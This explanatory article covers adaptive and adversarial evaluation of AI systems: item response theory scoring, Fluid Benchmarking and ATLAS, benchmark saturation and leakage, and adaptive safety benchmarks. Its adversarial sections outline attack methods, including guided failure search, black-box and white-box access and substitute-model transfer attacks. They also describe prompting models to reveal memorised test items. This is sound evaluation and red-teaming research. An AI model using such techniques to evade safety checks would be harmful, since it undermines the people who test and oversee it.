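# Adaptive and adversarial evaluation of AI systems

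## What adaptive and adversarial tests measure

Most tests of artificial intelligence (AI) systems are static benchmarks, which give every system the same questions or tasks. An adaptive test chooses each question based on the system's earlier answers, for example by moving to harder questions after a run of correct answers. Researchers use adaptive tests mainly to measure a system with fewer questions. An adversarial evaluation searches for inputs on which the system fails, mainly to find weaknesses that an ordinary test would miss.

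A benchmark is a set of items, each of which is a question or task with a rule for scoring the answer. In the simplest case, a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, and the score of the system under test, called the target system, is the share of items it gets right. One full run of a language model through the HELM benchmark can take more than 4,000 hours of graphics-processor time, according to *From Static Benchmarks to Adaptive Testing* (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which argues that AI evaluation should borrow methods from the testing of people.

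Adaptive and adversarial tests have separate histories. Psychologists began work on adaptive testing in the middle of the twentieth century, and computerised adaptive tests later spread to large examinations such as the GMAT and GRE, which graduate schools use for admission. The term "adversarial examples" comes from image recognition. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took pictures that a neural network classified correctly and changed the pixels by amounts too small to notice, which made the network label every picture an ostrich. They used numerical optimisation to search for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), first published in 2013, developed a similar attack on several widely used classifiers. The idea is older than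 either paper. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates the field to 2004, when researchers got spam past filters with a few well-chosen changes to the text.

### Why fixed tests lose value

A static benchmark separates two systems only through the items that one gets right and the other gets wrong. Items that are easy or impossible for both don't change the difference between their scores, which means many items add little to the comparison. In *Are We Testing Too Much?*, a survey of 119 papers, Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that fewer than 20% of the items in several popular benchmarks give results close to those of the full set.

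As systems improve, the items that still separate them run out, and the benchmark saturates. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the top systems are statistically indistinguishable and their scores approach the highest the test seems to allow. They divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap to get a ratio R, and define a saturation index as exp(−R²). The index equals 1 when the top five systems tie and falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to its standard error. Of 60 language-model benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or more.

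That count depends on a modelling choice. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues replaced the number of items with its square root, so a test of 10,000 items counts as if it had 100. If the true number is used, only 18% of the benchmarks stay in the same saturation band, out of five, although their ranking hardly changes. The formula also partly produces the finding that larger tests saturate less, because more items mean a smaller standard error. Keeping the questions secret did not seem to reduce saturation, but the sample included only four private benchmarks. A saturated test is not always a bad one, because if it was valid to begin with, the systems may simply have mastered the task.

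A high score is weaker evidence of ability when the test questions have leaked into the training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the common ways this happens. Web scrapes pick up the benchmark's own files, or blog posts and worked solutions that discuss the questions. Fine-tuning sets contain similar questions, and some developers add benchmark questions on purpose. Deleting exact copies from the training data does not remove paraphrases.

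*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a direct way to detect leaked test questions. The researchers took four openly released base models, which continue a given text, gave each one a few solved examples and a test question, and let it keep writing past its answer. Some models produced further questions from the same test, with the official answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in the programming benchmark HumanEval with their reference solutions, in one case including a typing error, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%. When the researchers marked every leaked item wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first of the four models to last. The adjusted score probably understates the model's ability, because it could have solved some of the leaked items unaided. However, the method misses anything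 the model had memorised but did not recite.

Some apparent errors are the fault of the test. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes ambiguous questions, wrong answer keys and grading faults, such as a grader that accepts "4" but rejects "4.00". These false failures tend to be concentrated among the items that systems most often get wrong. For *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical questions, the language model Claude Opus 5.5 audited 612 answer keys, and 125 of its objections stood. The audit included 94 questions that all twelve tested models had missed, with at least eight giving the same unofficial answer. Objections stood for 59 of those 94. Clinicians have not yet reviewed the verdicts, but the pattern matters because any method that searches for failures will find broken items along with real weaknesses. Statistics can help separate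 the two. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used the answers of 114 models to rank suspicious items, and 95% of the top 200 turned out to be mislabelled or to have no single defensible answer.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from open-source projects, had all of these problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Software engineers reviewed 138 tasks that an OpenAI model did not consistently solve and found material flaws in 82 of them (59.4%), mostly tests that rejected working code. A system that failed those 82 tasks and solved everything else would score about 84%. Yet GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them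 drew on remembered release notes for the software. When scores are already close to 84%, a higher one could easily result from more exposure to the answers.

### Three different quantities

Write s(x) for the score of the target system on input x, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Average-case performance is the expected score on inputs from a stated distribution D:

A = E[s(x)], with x drawn from D

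A static benchmark estimates A for whatever distribution its items represent. A few hundred or a few thousand random items are enough to estimate this average quite well.

Worst-case performance is the lowest score on any input in a stated set S:

W = min s(x), over all x in S

With right-or-wrong scoring, W is 0 as soon as a single input in S produces an error. Researchers who study image classifiers usually work with a mixture of the two. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give it as

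E[ max L(f(x′), y) ], over all x′ within distance ε of x

Here f is the classifier, y is the correct label of x, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the answer gets worse. The formula takes the loss under the most damaging small change to each ordinary input x, then averages these losses over the ordinary inputs. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) notes that an average such as 90% accuracy under attack gives no information about the inputs that are easiest to attack.

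The third quantity, ability, is a position on a scale and not a share of correct answers. Item response theory, a family of statistical models from the testing of people, links it to the answers through a formula such as

P(correct answer to item i) = 1 / (1 + exp(−aᵢ(θ − bᵢ)))

where θ is the system's ability, bᵢ the difficulty of the item and aᵢ its discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. At θ = bᵢ the chance is even. Testers first estimate difficulty and discrimination from the answers of earlier systems, a step known as calibration. The scale takes its meaning from those systems: an ability of 1.6, in an example that Zhuang and colleagues give, lies 1.6 standard deviations above their average.

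An adaptive test of this kind estimates θ. Because the model accounts for item difficulty, two systems can answer different items and still receive comparable scores, and the test can skip items that are far too easy or too hard for the system. An adversarial search bounds W from above, since the true worst case is at least as bad as the worst result the search finds.

A confirmed failure proves that a weakness exists, but a search that finds no failures doesn't rule one out, because a different search might succeed. *New CleverHans Feature* (2018), a post about a software library of attacks, explains why running several attacks and reporting only the most successful one can understate the error rate. Suppose ten attacks each fool the system on a different tenth of the inputs. Each attack alone gives an error rate of 10%, but every input is vulnerable to one of them, so the true rate is 100%.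 The remedy is to count an input as an error if any of the attacks fools the system on it, though the resulting figure is still only a lower bound on the error rate.

### A toy example

Suppose a system has 10,000 possible inputs, arranged in a 100-by-100 grid so that similar inputs are next to each other. The system is wrong on a 10-by-10 block of inputs in the middle of the grid and right everywhere else. Its average-case performance is 99%, and its worst-case performance is 0.

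A tester who draws fifty inputs at random will miss the block with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%, and will report a perfect score. The tester needs about 300 draws to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure. An adaptive test may do no better. If earlier systems handled the block without trouble, its items will have been calibrated as easy, and an adaptive test seldom gives easy items to a strong system.

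Suppose the system also reports its confidence in each answer, and this confidence drops steadily as inputs get closer to the block. A correct answer with low confidence is then a near miss, and a searcher can follow the near misses to the block. The searcher starts anywhere, tests the inputs ten places up, down, left and right, moves to the one with the lowest confidence, and repeats. This reaches the block from any starting point in at most ten moves and 32 tests. Once inside, the searcher can find the other failures by testing neighbouring inputs.

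The search is easier in this example than it may be in practice, because real confidence scores can be flat or misleading. The example also shows why search results are a poor measure of how often a system fails. One failure in 32 tests does not mean that the system fails 3% of the time, and a searcher who has found this block still doesn't know whether the grid contains another.

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018), a paper from the AI company DeepMind, compared random testing with a guided search for failures. One trained agent drove a simulated car and failed if it hit a wall, and another kept a simulated humanoid standing and failed if it fell. The researchers trained a second network on records of earlier, weaker versions of each agent to predict failure from the starting conditions. They then sampled many starting conditions and ran the agent only on the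 one with the highest predicted risk. For the driving agent, the guided search needed a median of 5 runs to find a crash, while random testing needed 1,000. For the humanoid, the figures were 33 and 110,000. The method relies on the finished agent failing in ways similar to its earlier versions, so it would miss a wholly new kind of failure.

Uesato and colleagues also found a way to estimate the true failure rate from a biased search. If testers know how much more often the search picks a given starting condition than random sampling would, they can give failures from that condition proportionally less weight. With this correction, 750 driving runs were enough to estimate the crash rate within a factor of three 95% of the time, compared with 11,000 for random testing. Most adversarial searches don't record these probabilities, so their results cannot serve as estimates of A.

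### What the searcher knows and spends

How fast a search goes depends on what the searcher can see. The table applies three common levels of access to the toy example.

| Access | Usual name | Tests needed to reach the block |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Decision-based black box | About 100 on average |
| Answers with scores, such as confidence | Score-based black box | At most 32 |
| Full internals | White box | At most 11 |

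A searcher who sees only final answers has to guess until the first hit, because every input outside the block looks the same. Full access to the system's internals lets the searcher calculate which way confidence falls, so each move needs only one test. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (2021) uses these distinctions to classify attacks. It also describes how an attacker with limited access can train a substitute model, attack it with full knowledge of its internals, and try the results on the real target. This often works. Szegedy and colleagues had already found that many of their altered images also fooled networks with a different design or different training data.

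Carlini and colleagues advise anyone testing a defence to assume, as cryptographers do, that the attacker knows everything about how it works. A defence that withstands a fully informed attacker will also withstand a less informed one, but the reverse is not necessarily true.

The other limit is the search budget, meaning the attempts, computation or human time spent looking for failures. A larger budget makes the search of the allowed inputs S more thorough, whereas widening S, for instance by permitting larger changes to an image, changes the question being tested. Reports of an attack success rate, the share of attacked tasks on which the attacker reaches the goal, therefore need to state the budget, especially since repeated attempts raise the chance of at least one success. When OpenAI looked for leaked SWE-bench tasks, for example, it gave GPT-5 fifteen turns per task to try different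 ways of getting each target model to reveal remembered details.

Even a large number of random tests can miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails one time in a billion. Uesato and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to pick the most reliable of 50 versions of their humanoid agent. Random testing gave them no basis for choosing among the 36 versions that never fell.

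## Fluid Benchmarking, a test that picks each question from earlier answers

*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) introduced Fluid Benchmarking, an adaptive test for following a language model through its training. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals and test each one to see whether training is still helping. The first checkpoints guess almost at random and the last ones answer many questions correctly, so any short fixed test is likely to be too hard at the start or too easy at the end.

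### From old results to the next question

The method starts from existing test results. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly released models, records which items each model answered correctly. Hofmann and colleagues used its records for 102 models on six benchmarks. They left out the six models they planned to test and their close relatives. They also left out fine-tuned and merged models, because groups of near-copies could distort the estimates. For each benchmark, this gave them a table of ones and zeros with a row for each model and a column for each item.

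They then fitted the two-parameter logistic model, the item response formula from the previous section, to each table. In the formula, aᵢ and bᵢ are the discrimination and difficulty of item i, and Pᵢ(θ) is the chance that a system of ability θ answers it correctly. Fitting means estimating the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that best account for the whole table. It assumes that a model's answers are linked only by its ability, so two models of equal ability have the same chance of answering any given item correctly. After this calibration, the item values stay fixed.

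A new model's ability estimate balances two considerations: how probable its answers would be at each level of ability, and a prior, which is an assumption about likely abilities before any answers come in. The estimate is the ability at which the product of the two is highest. If the prior is a standard normal curve, centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the estimate satisfies

θ = Σ aᵢ(uᵢ − Pᵢ(θ))

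where uᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the sum runs over the items asked so far. Each term is the difference between the actual result and the expected one, multiplied by the item's discrimination. A right answer to a very easy item adds almost nothing, and a wrong answer to it subtracts a good deal.

If two models answer the same items, this formula gives the higher ability to the model whose correctly answered items have the higher total discrimination. Difficulty affects how the models rank only if they answer different items, as they do in an adaptive test.

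The next item is the one with the highest Fisher information at the current estimate. Fisher information measures how much an answer should narrow down the ability, and for this model it is

Iᵢ(θ) = aᵢ² Pᵢ(θ)(1 − Pᵢ(θ))

The product P(1 − P) peaks at ¼ when the model has an even chance of answering correctly, and approaches 0 as success or failure becomes almost certain. An item therefore supplies the most information, aᵢ²/4, when its difficulty equals the model's ability. Doubling an item's discrimination quadruples this maximum.

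After each answer the program re-estimates the ability, recalculates the information of every unused item and picks again. It can stop after a set number of items or when the estimate is precise enough. The usual measure of precision is the standard error,

SE = 1 / √(Σ Iᵢ(θ))

summed over the items asked. A standard error of 0.3, for example, requires total information of about 11, which takes at least 20 items with a discrimination of 1.5.

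### An example with four items

Suppose a bank holds four items, the prior on ability is standard normal, and the test starts at an ability estimate of 0. The table gives each item's information at the start and after each possible first answer.

| Item | Discrimination | Difficulty | Information at 0 | After a right answer to B | After a wrong answer to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | −1.5 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
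| B | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.55 | used | used |
| C | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| D | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.17 |

Item B comes first because it is the most informative. At an ability of 0, the model has about a 43% chance of answering it correctly. If the model gets B right, the ability estimate rises to about 0.555, the solution of θ = 1.5(1 − P_B(θ)), and the hard item D becomes the most informative. If the model gets B wrong, the estimate falls to about −0.42, the solution of θ = −1.5 P_B(θ), and the easy item A comes next.

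Suppose the model answered B correctly and is then given D. Another right answer raises the estimate to about 1.11, while a wrong one lowers it to about 0.34. The estimate stays above 0 even after a wrong answer because failing a hard item is weak evidence of low ability.

The test doesn't pick C at either step, even though C's difficulty exactly matches the starting ability. C's low discrimination limits its information to 0.16, which B and D can exceed even when their difficulty is a poor match for the model's ability. After a wrong first answer, the choice between A, D and C is close. A bank of thousands of items would usually contain several much better candidates.

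### Six models followed through training

Hofmann and colleagues tested the method on 467 checkpoints from six models: Amber-6.7B, OLMo1-7B, OLMo2-7B, Pythia-2.8B, Pythia-6.9B and K2-65B. The number before the "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters. The six benchmarks were ARC Challenge (science questions), GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU (questions from 57 subjects), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) and HellaSwag (picking the most sensible ending to a short passage, with wrong endings chosen because they fooled earlier models). The 2,802 pairs of checkpoint and benchmark produced more than 13 million answers to individual items.

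The Fluid Benchmarking paper compared three ways of testing with the same number of items. The first drew items at random and reported the share correct. The second also drew items at random but converted the answers into an ability estimate. The third, Fluid Benchmarking, used the ability estimate and chose the items adaptively. The comparison shows how much of any gain comes from the scoring and how much from the selection.

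They judged the results in three ways. For validity, they used a model's result on one benchmark to predict its rank on another that tests a similar skill, pairing ARC Challenge with MMLU and HellaSwag with WinoGrande, and counted how many places the prediction was off. For variance, they measured how much the training curve jumps about:

TV = n/(n − 1) × Σ |xₜ₊₁ − xₜ| / |xₙ − x₁|

Here xₜ is the result at checkpoint t and n is the number of checkpoints. A curve that only rises scores close to 1, and a score of 20 means the ups and downs add up to about 20 times the overall change. The measure of saturation is the rank correlation between the order of the checkpoints and their results, which is 1 if every checkpoint improves on the one before.

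| Measure | Items | Random, share correct | Random, ability | Fluid Benchmarking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank error (lower is better) | 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| | 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| | 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| Total variation (lower is better) | 10 | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| | 100 | 19.8 | 17.8 | 6.1 |
| | 500 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |
| Correlation with training order (higher is better) | 10 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
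| | 100 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| | 500 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

Most of the gain in validity comes from the scoring. With 100 items, switching from the share of correct answers to an ability estimate cuts the rank error by 6.3 places, and adaptive selection cuts it by another 1.9. Most of the reduction in variance comes from the selection, which removes 11.7 points of total variation, while the scoring removes 2.0. Selection also accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement in saturation. With 500 items, selection hardly affects validity but still more than halves the variance.

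Validity here means only agreement with another benchmark, which may share the same faults. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) used human preference as the standard instead in *Lost in Benchmarks?*. They fitted a neural-network version of item response theory to 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks and found marked weaknesses in the benchmarks' measurement quality. They then used the item estimates to build smaller benchmarks that agreed better with human preference.

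Fluid Benchmarking also avoids most faulty items. Hofmann and colleagues checked the items it picked against MMLU-Redux, a project that looked for errors in MMLU's questions and answer keys. A random 100-item test contained 0.75 mislabelled items on average, and an adaptive one contained 0.01. When the answer key is wrong, strong models are marked wrong about as often as weak ones, or more often, so calibration gives the item a low discrimination. The information formula squares discrimination, so the program seldom picks such an item.

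The clearest example of delayed saturation is OLMo2-7B on HellaSwag. Over the last 30% of training, its accuracy on 500 random items fluctuated around the same level, while its ability estimate from 500 adaptive items kept rising. The model was apparently still improving on hard items, but the easy items it had already mastered obscured this improvement in the random sample.

Fluid Benchmarking ended a test when the standard error of the ability estimate fell below the average gap in ability between neighbouring models on the leaderboard. OLMo1-7B needed about 20 HellaSwag items to reach that precision early in training and more than 80 midway through. This result covers only one model and one benchmark, so other tests may need quite different lengths.

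The researchers fitted each benchmark separately because using a single ability for all six gave a misleading result. Amber-6.7B's estimated ability on TruthfulQA rose during training, although the model was becoming less truthful. The shared scale favoured the TruthfulQA items that followed the general trend. Giving each benchmark between two and five abilities did not consistently improve the fit.

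### Does item response theory add noise?

A year earlier, Madaan, Singh and colleagues had advised against using these methods to reduce noise in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024). They trained ten models with 7 billion parameters that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines a model's starting values. They saved 21 checkpoints of each model and measured how much the ten models' scores varied on each benchmark. A developer comparing two sets of training data needs to know this variation, because a smaller difference in scores could be due to the seed alone.

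Madaan and colleagues examined methods that pick a small fixed set of items and score it with item response theory. The best known is tinyBenchmarks, which uses about 100 items per benchmark. They found that such methods could increase the spread in scores between seeds, and wrote of the "false promise" of item response theory. For small models, a much simpler change was better at reducing the spread. On MMLU, a model normally picks the letter of an answer. When the researchers compared the probabilities of the full answer texts instead, the standard deviation between seeds fell from 0.57 to 0.22 percentage points.

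Hofmann and colleagues reply that the problem is using a fixed set of items. In their experiment, tinyBenchmarks had a total variation of 30.5, compared with 19.8 for accuracy on 100 random items and 6.1 for Fluid Benchmarking. They conclude that item response theory reduces noise only when the test also adapts to the model.

Their results by benchmark support Madaan and colleagues more than the averages suggest. With 100 random items, ability scoring raised the variation on three of the six benchmarks: from 3.8 to 12.0 on HellaSwag, from 14.6 to 22.1 on WinoGrande and from 22.2 to 28.9 on GSM8K. The average still fell because variation on MMLU dropped from 49.7 to 20.8. Without MMLU, the average rises from 13.8 to 17.2. The increases probably occur because a few highly discriminating items dominate the estimate when the rest of the sample is uninformative. Fluid Benchmarking had the lowest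 variation on all six benchmarks, so the case for adaptive selection doesn't depend on MMLU.

The measure of variation divides by the change between the first and last checkpoints, so it can be inflated when a model barely rises above guessing and that change is very small. This may be why accuracy on the full benchmarks had a total variation of 23.8, more than twice the figure for 500 random items, even though a larger sample should be steadier.

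Another difference is that Madaan and colleagues compared separate training runs, while Hofmann and colleagues compared successive checkpoints of the same run. A test that gives a smooth curve within each run could still give different results for two runs with different seeds. Settling the dispute would take an adaptive test of the ten seed models, which Hofmann and colleagues did not do.

### Finished models and larger calibrations

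Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, developed a similar system called ATLAS for models that have finished training. They calibrated each of five benchmarks on more than 3,000 models and gave every item a third parameter:

Pᵢ(θ) = cᵢ + (1 − cᵢ) / (1 + exp(−aᵢ(θ − bᵢ)))

The new parameter cᵢ is the chance that a very weak model answers correctly, for example by guessing among four options. With this parameter, a right answer to a hard item can count for more than a right answer to an easy one, even when two models take the same test. Two models that each got 83.3% of WinoGrande right received ability scores of 1.2 and 0.6, because the first did better on the hard items.

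ATLAS picks each item at random from the five most informative, so that it does not keep using the same few. It asks between 30 and 500 items, stopping once the standard error reaches a chosen limit. For HellaSwag, the researchers first removed items that barely distinguished between models, which left 5,600. With a standard error limit of 0.1, ATLAS needed 41 items on average, and its ability estimates differed from those of the whole bank by an average of 0.157, compared with 0.240 for 100 random items.

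The error of 0.157 is larger than the stopping rule implies, since estimates with a standard error of 0.1 should be off by about 0.08 on average. Much of the difference arises because Li and colleagues used one method to estimate ability from the short test and another for the whole bank. When they used the short test's method for both, the error fell to 0.087.

Many users want to know the score on the full benchmark. ATLAS estimates it by filling in the unasked items with predictions:

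estimated score = (number correct among asked items + Σ Pᵢ(θ) over unasked items) / N

where N is the number of items in the bank. On HellaSwag, the result was off by 2.0 percentage points on average with 41 adaptive items and by 2.4 with 100 random ones. On GSM8K, the error was 3.9 points with 70 adaptive items and 2.6 with 100 random ones. The shorter test alone would account for an increase to only about 3.1. Items that are good for locating a model's ability can be a poor sample of the benchmark as a whole.

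*Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation*, by Truong, Tu and colleagues at Stanford University, adds adaptive testing to HELM, the large benchmark collection mentioned earlier for its cost. The team used the Rasch model, which gives every question the same discrimination. If all AI models answer the same questions, the Rasch model ranks them in the same order as their share of correct answers, so any benefit must come from how the questions are chosen. The team used the answers of 183 AI models to calibrate more than 78,000 questions from 22 datasets. To check the fit, they hid some answers and predicted whether each was right. Given one right answer and one wrong one, the Rasch model gave the right one the higher probability of being correct 83% of the time.

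The main demonstration used Llama 3.1 8B, a model left out of the calibration, on a dataset of online comments. Over the first 200 questions, adaptive selection gave ability estimates closer to the full-test estimate than random selection did. HELM users can now run such tests with the published difficulties, which spares small laboratories the cost of calibration, their largest obstacle.

An adaptive test can also be calibrated on people's answers. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used 2,815 confidential questions from a Chinese examination for medical students, with difficulties estimated from the answers of more than 40,000 students. They gave 38 language models both the full bank and an adaptive test that stopped at a standard error of 0.3. The adaptive test used about 37 questions,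 or 1.3% of the bank, and its results correlated at 0.988 with those of the full bank.

Such a high correlation is easier to achieve when the models differ widely, and these ranged from half a billion to more than 120 billion parameters. With a standard error of 0.3 for each model, two ability estimates must be about 0.83 apart for a tester to be 95% confident that the models differ. This precision is enough for the first screening the researchers propose, but too coarse for comparing two models of similar ability.

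### Scores between right and wrong

Summaries and translations usually get a score on a scale instead of a mark of right or wrong. Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026), in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, extended the method to scores between 0 and 1. They treat the score on an item as a draw from a normal distribution with

mean μ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − bᵢ))) and variance kμ(1 − μ)

where k describes how noisy the scores are and takes one value for the whole dataset. The variance is greatest when the expected score is 0.5, just as a right-or-wrong answer is least predictable at even odds. The information of an item is then approximately μ(1 − μ)/k, and the rest of the adaptive procedure stays the same.

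Their program chooses questions to rank several models. It compares models that are next to each other in the current ranking and stops testing a pair once it has established their order with 95% confidence. If the order is still unclear, it tests whichever of the two models should give the larger reduction in uncertainty for the money.

The researchers ranked groups of four held-out models on nine combinations of dataset and scoring method. They measured success with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With about 2% of the items, the adaptive program averaged 0.75, a fixed set of the most discriminating items 0.71, and random sampling 0.62. The adaptive program and the fixed set each did best on four of the nine combinations, and random sampling did best on one.

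The program was right about 99% of the pairs it ordered with confidence, but it declared 51% of all pairs tied, while the full tests showed ties in only 26%. Much of this gap comes from the researchers' budget, which allowed the equivalent of about 20 items per model, while the stopping rule would have needed roughly 30 to 100. The 2% figure also excludes calibration, which breaks even only after about 70 later model evaluations on the same dataset.

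### A test of a working product

Most of these experiments compare many models on public benchmarks, but a company more often tests one product repeatedly as it changes. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, September 2026) reported on an agent that answers questions about data for tens of thousands of monthly users. Lin works at Meta, where She also worked at the time of the study. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks in several steps with software tools, which makes each test item expensive to run. One run of the agent's 519-question benchmark took about three hours.

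She and Lin had the results of 574 past runs. They calibrated on the first 287, covering 28 days, and used the later 287 to see how well a partial test would have predicted the full pass rate. Their simplest adaptive test, which used the Rasch model, did worse than random sampling on short tests. With 20 questions, its average error was 9.79 percentage points, compared with 7.22 for random sampling. The errors were equal at about 100 questions, and at 200 the adaptive test had the smaller error, 1.37 points compared with 1.79.

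A version that gave each run several ability scores instead of one had lower error at every test length, including 1.97 points with 100 questions and 1.03 with 200. Hofmann and colleagues had found no consistent benefit from extra abilities, but they were modelling multiple-choice benchmarks and short mathematics problems. An agent may fail because of poor reasoning in one run and a broken tool in another, and a single score can't represent both.

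Even so, She and Lin chose a fixed set of questions over the adaptive test. They sorted the questions by difficulty, divided them into equal groups and took the middle question from each. This set had an error of 2.65 points with 100 questions and 1.40 with 200. It was less accurate than the best adaptive test, but the company's system could run all the questions at the same time, whereas an adaptive test needs each answer before it can choose the next question. A fixed set also lets developers see which questions a new version has started to fail. Without recalibration, the set beat random sampling at 11 of 12 test lengths on runs from five other families of agents.

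### When a new model does not resemble the old ones

Calibration makes an adaptive test efficient but also limits what it can measure. If none of the 102 calibration models solved a group of items, their results don't show which of those items are hard and which are nearly impossible, so all of them receive about the same maximum difficulty. A model stronger than all the calibration models quickly reaches these items, and the test cannot measure how much stronger it is. Hofmann and colleagues recommend regularly updating the calibration with newer models. ATLAS discards items that no calibration model solved, which keeps the estimates stable but lowers the highest ability the test can measure.

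Wrong answer keys also tend to be more common among these unsolved items, as in the audit of medical questions described earlier. If every calibration model missed an item, their answers cannot show whether the item is hard or its key is wrong, so the protection against mislabelled items is weakest for the strongest models.

Models that take different tests are also harder to compare. On HellaSwag, two models tested with ATLAS shared only about 11% of their items, or four or five questions out of 41, so comparing their scores depends almost entirely on the calibration being right for both. In their survey of benchmark compression, Ling and colleagues warn that these different question sequences make results harder to compare and reproduce, and they recommend keeping a complete log of every test. Varying the questions does make it harder for developers to train a model on a short list of known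 items, but Balkır and colleagues point out that this advantage shrinks if the most informative items are predictable.

The gain from selection also depends on the benchmark. It should be largest where a few items discriminate far better than the rest, and small where all items are about equally informative. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that safety benchmarks vary widely in this respect.

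Two studies directly tested what happens when new models differ from those used in the calibration. Li and colleagues calibrated the ARC benchmark on models released before May 2024 and tested 322 later ones. The average error in the ability estimates rose from 0.084 to 0.126. For Mixtral, a family of models with a different internal design, it rose only to 0.091. All of these were open models from the same leaderboard, so a much larger jump in capability could increase the error more.

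Balkır and colleagues left three whole model families out of their calibration. On these new models, the adaptive program's average agreement with the true ranking (τ) was 0.76, compared with 0.63 for the fixed set and 0.58 for random sampling. On TruthfulQA, the fixed set ranked the new models in roughly the reverse of their true order. These averages are rough, however, because with only three models to rank, a single swapped pair lowers τ from 1 to 0.33. *Anchor Points* (2023), which uses earlier models' answers to select representative items, had already reported the same problem, as the patterns it learned did not carry over to every new model.

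Random sampling needs no calibration, so unfamiliar models cannot distort its results in this way. Ling and colleagues conclude that it can remain competitive when models change greatly, for example after a large rise in performance. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) explains that random sampling often does well but remains unstable, because the score depends on which items are drawn. For a model that answers 80% of a large benchmark correctly, the score on 100 random items has a standard error of 4 percentage points. That error is too large for ranking models with similar scores, but the tester can calculate it without relying on any earlier model.

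## Adaptive testing applied to safety benchmarks

The dependence on earlier models matters more for safety benchmarks, because fewer models have been tested on them and many models now score close to the maximum. Most items are harmful requests. A safe response, usually a refusal, scores 1 and an unsafe one scores 0. With this scoring, the item response formulas apply unchanged. A difficult item is one that most models answer unsafely, and "ability" is a tendency to respond safely.

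### Six benchmarks, adaptive and fixed

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, by Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, applied the Fluid Benchmarking procedure to six benchmarks. AIR-Bench 2024 covers 314 risk categories. Anthropic Red Team consists of dialogues in which people tried to provoke harmful answers, while HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests contain direct harmful requests. SafetyBench asks multiple-choice questions about safety. WMDP tests biology knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, so a wrong answer counts as safe.

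The researchers repeatedly set aside ten models at random, calibrated the items on the rest, and ranked the ten with a short test. They then computed the rank correlation between this ranking and the one from the full benchmark. Even with a correlation of 0.90, two separate pairs of models, each two ranks apart, could swap places among the ten.

The table gives the correlation at the length where the adaptive test first reached 0.90. The test never reached 0.90 on SafetyBench, so those figures are for 3,000 items, where the researchers stopped.

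| Benchmark | Models | Items in full | Items in short test | Adaptive | Fixed set | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 82 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 77 | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 77 | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 77 | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 29 | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
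| SafetyBench | 29 | 11,435 | 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

On the other five benchmarks, adaptive selection saved at least 80% of the items, and 99.9% on AIR-Bench 2024, where six prompts were enough.

Most of that saving doesn't require an adaptive test. The fixed set in the table comes from a greedy procedure that repeatedly adds the item that most reduces the total standard error across the calibration models. Fixed sets reached 0.90 with savings of 80% to 99.8%. Averaged over the five benchmarks, random items gave a correlation of 0.81, the fixed set 0.88 and the adaptive test 0.91, so choosing good items once accounted for roughly three-quarters of the improvement over random items. This comparison favours the adaptive test, because its results determined the test length. With longer tests of 38 to 260 items, the fixed set did as well as the adaptive test on every benchmark except HarmBench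 and SafetyBench, which behaved differently throughout.

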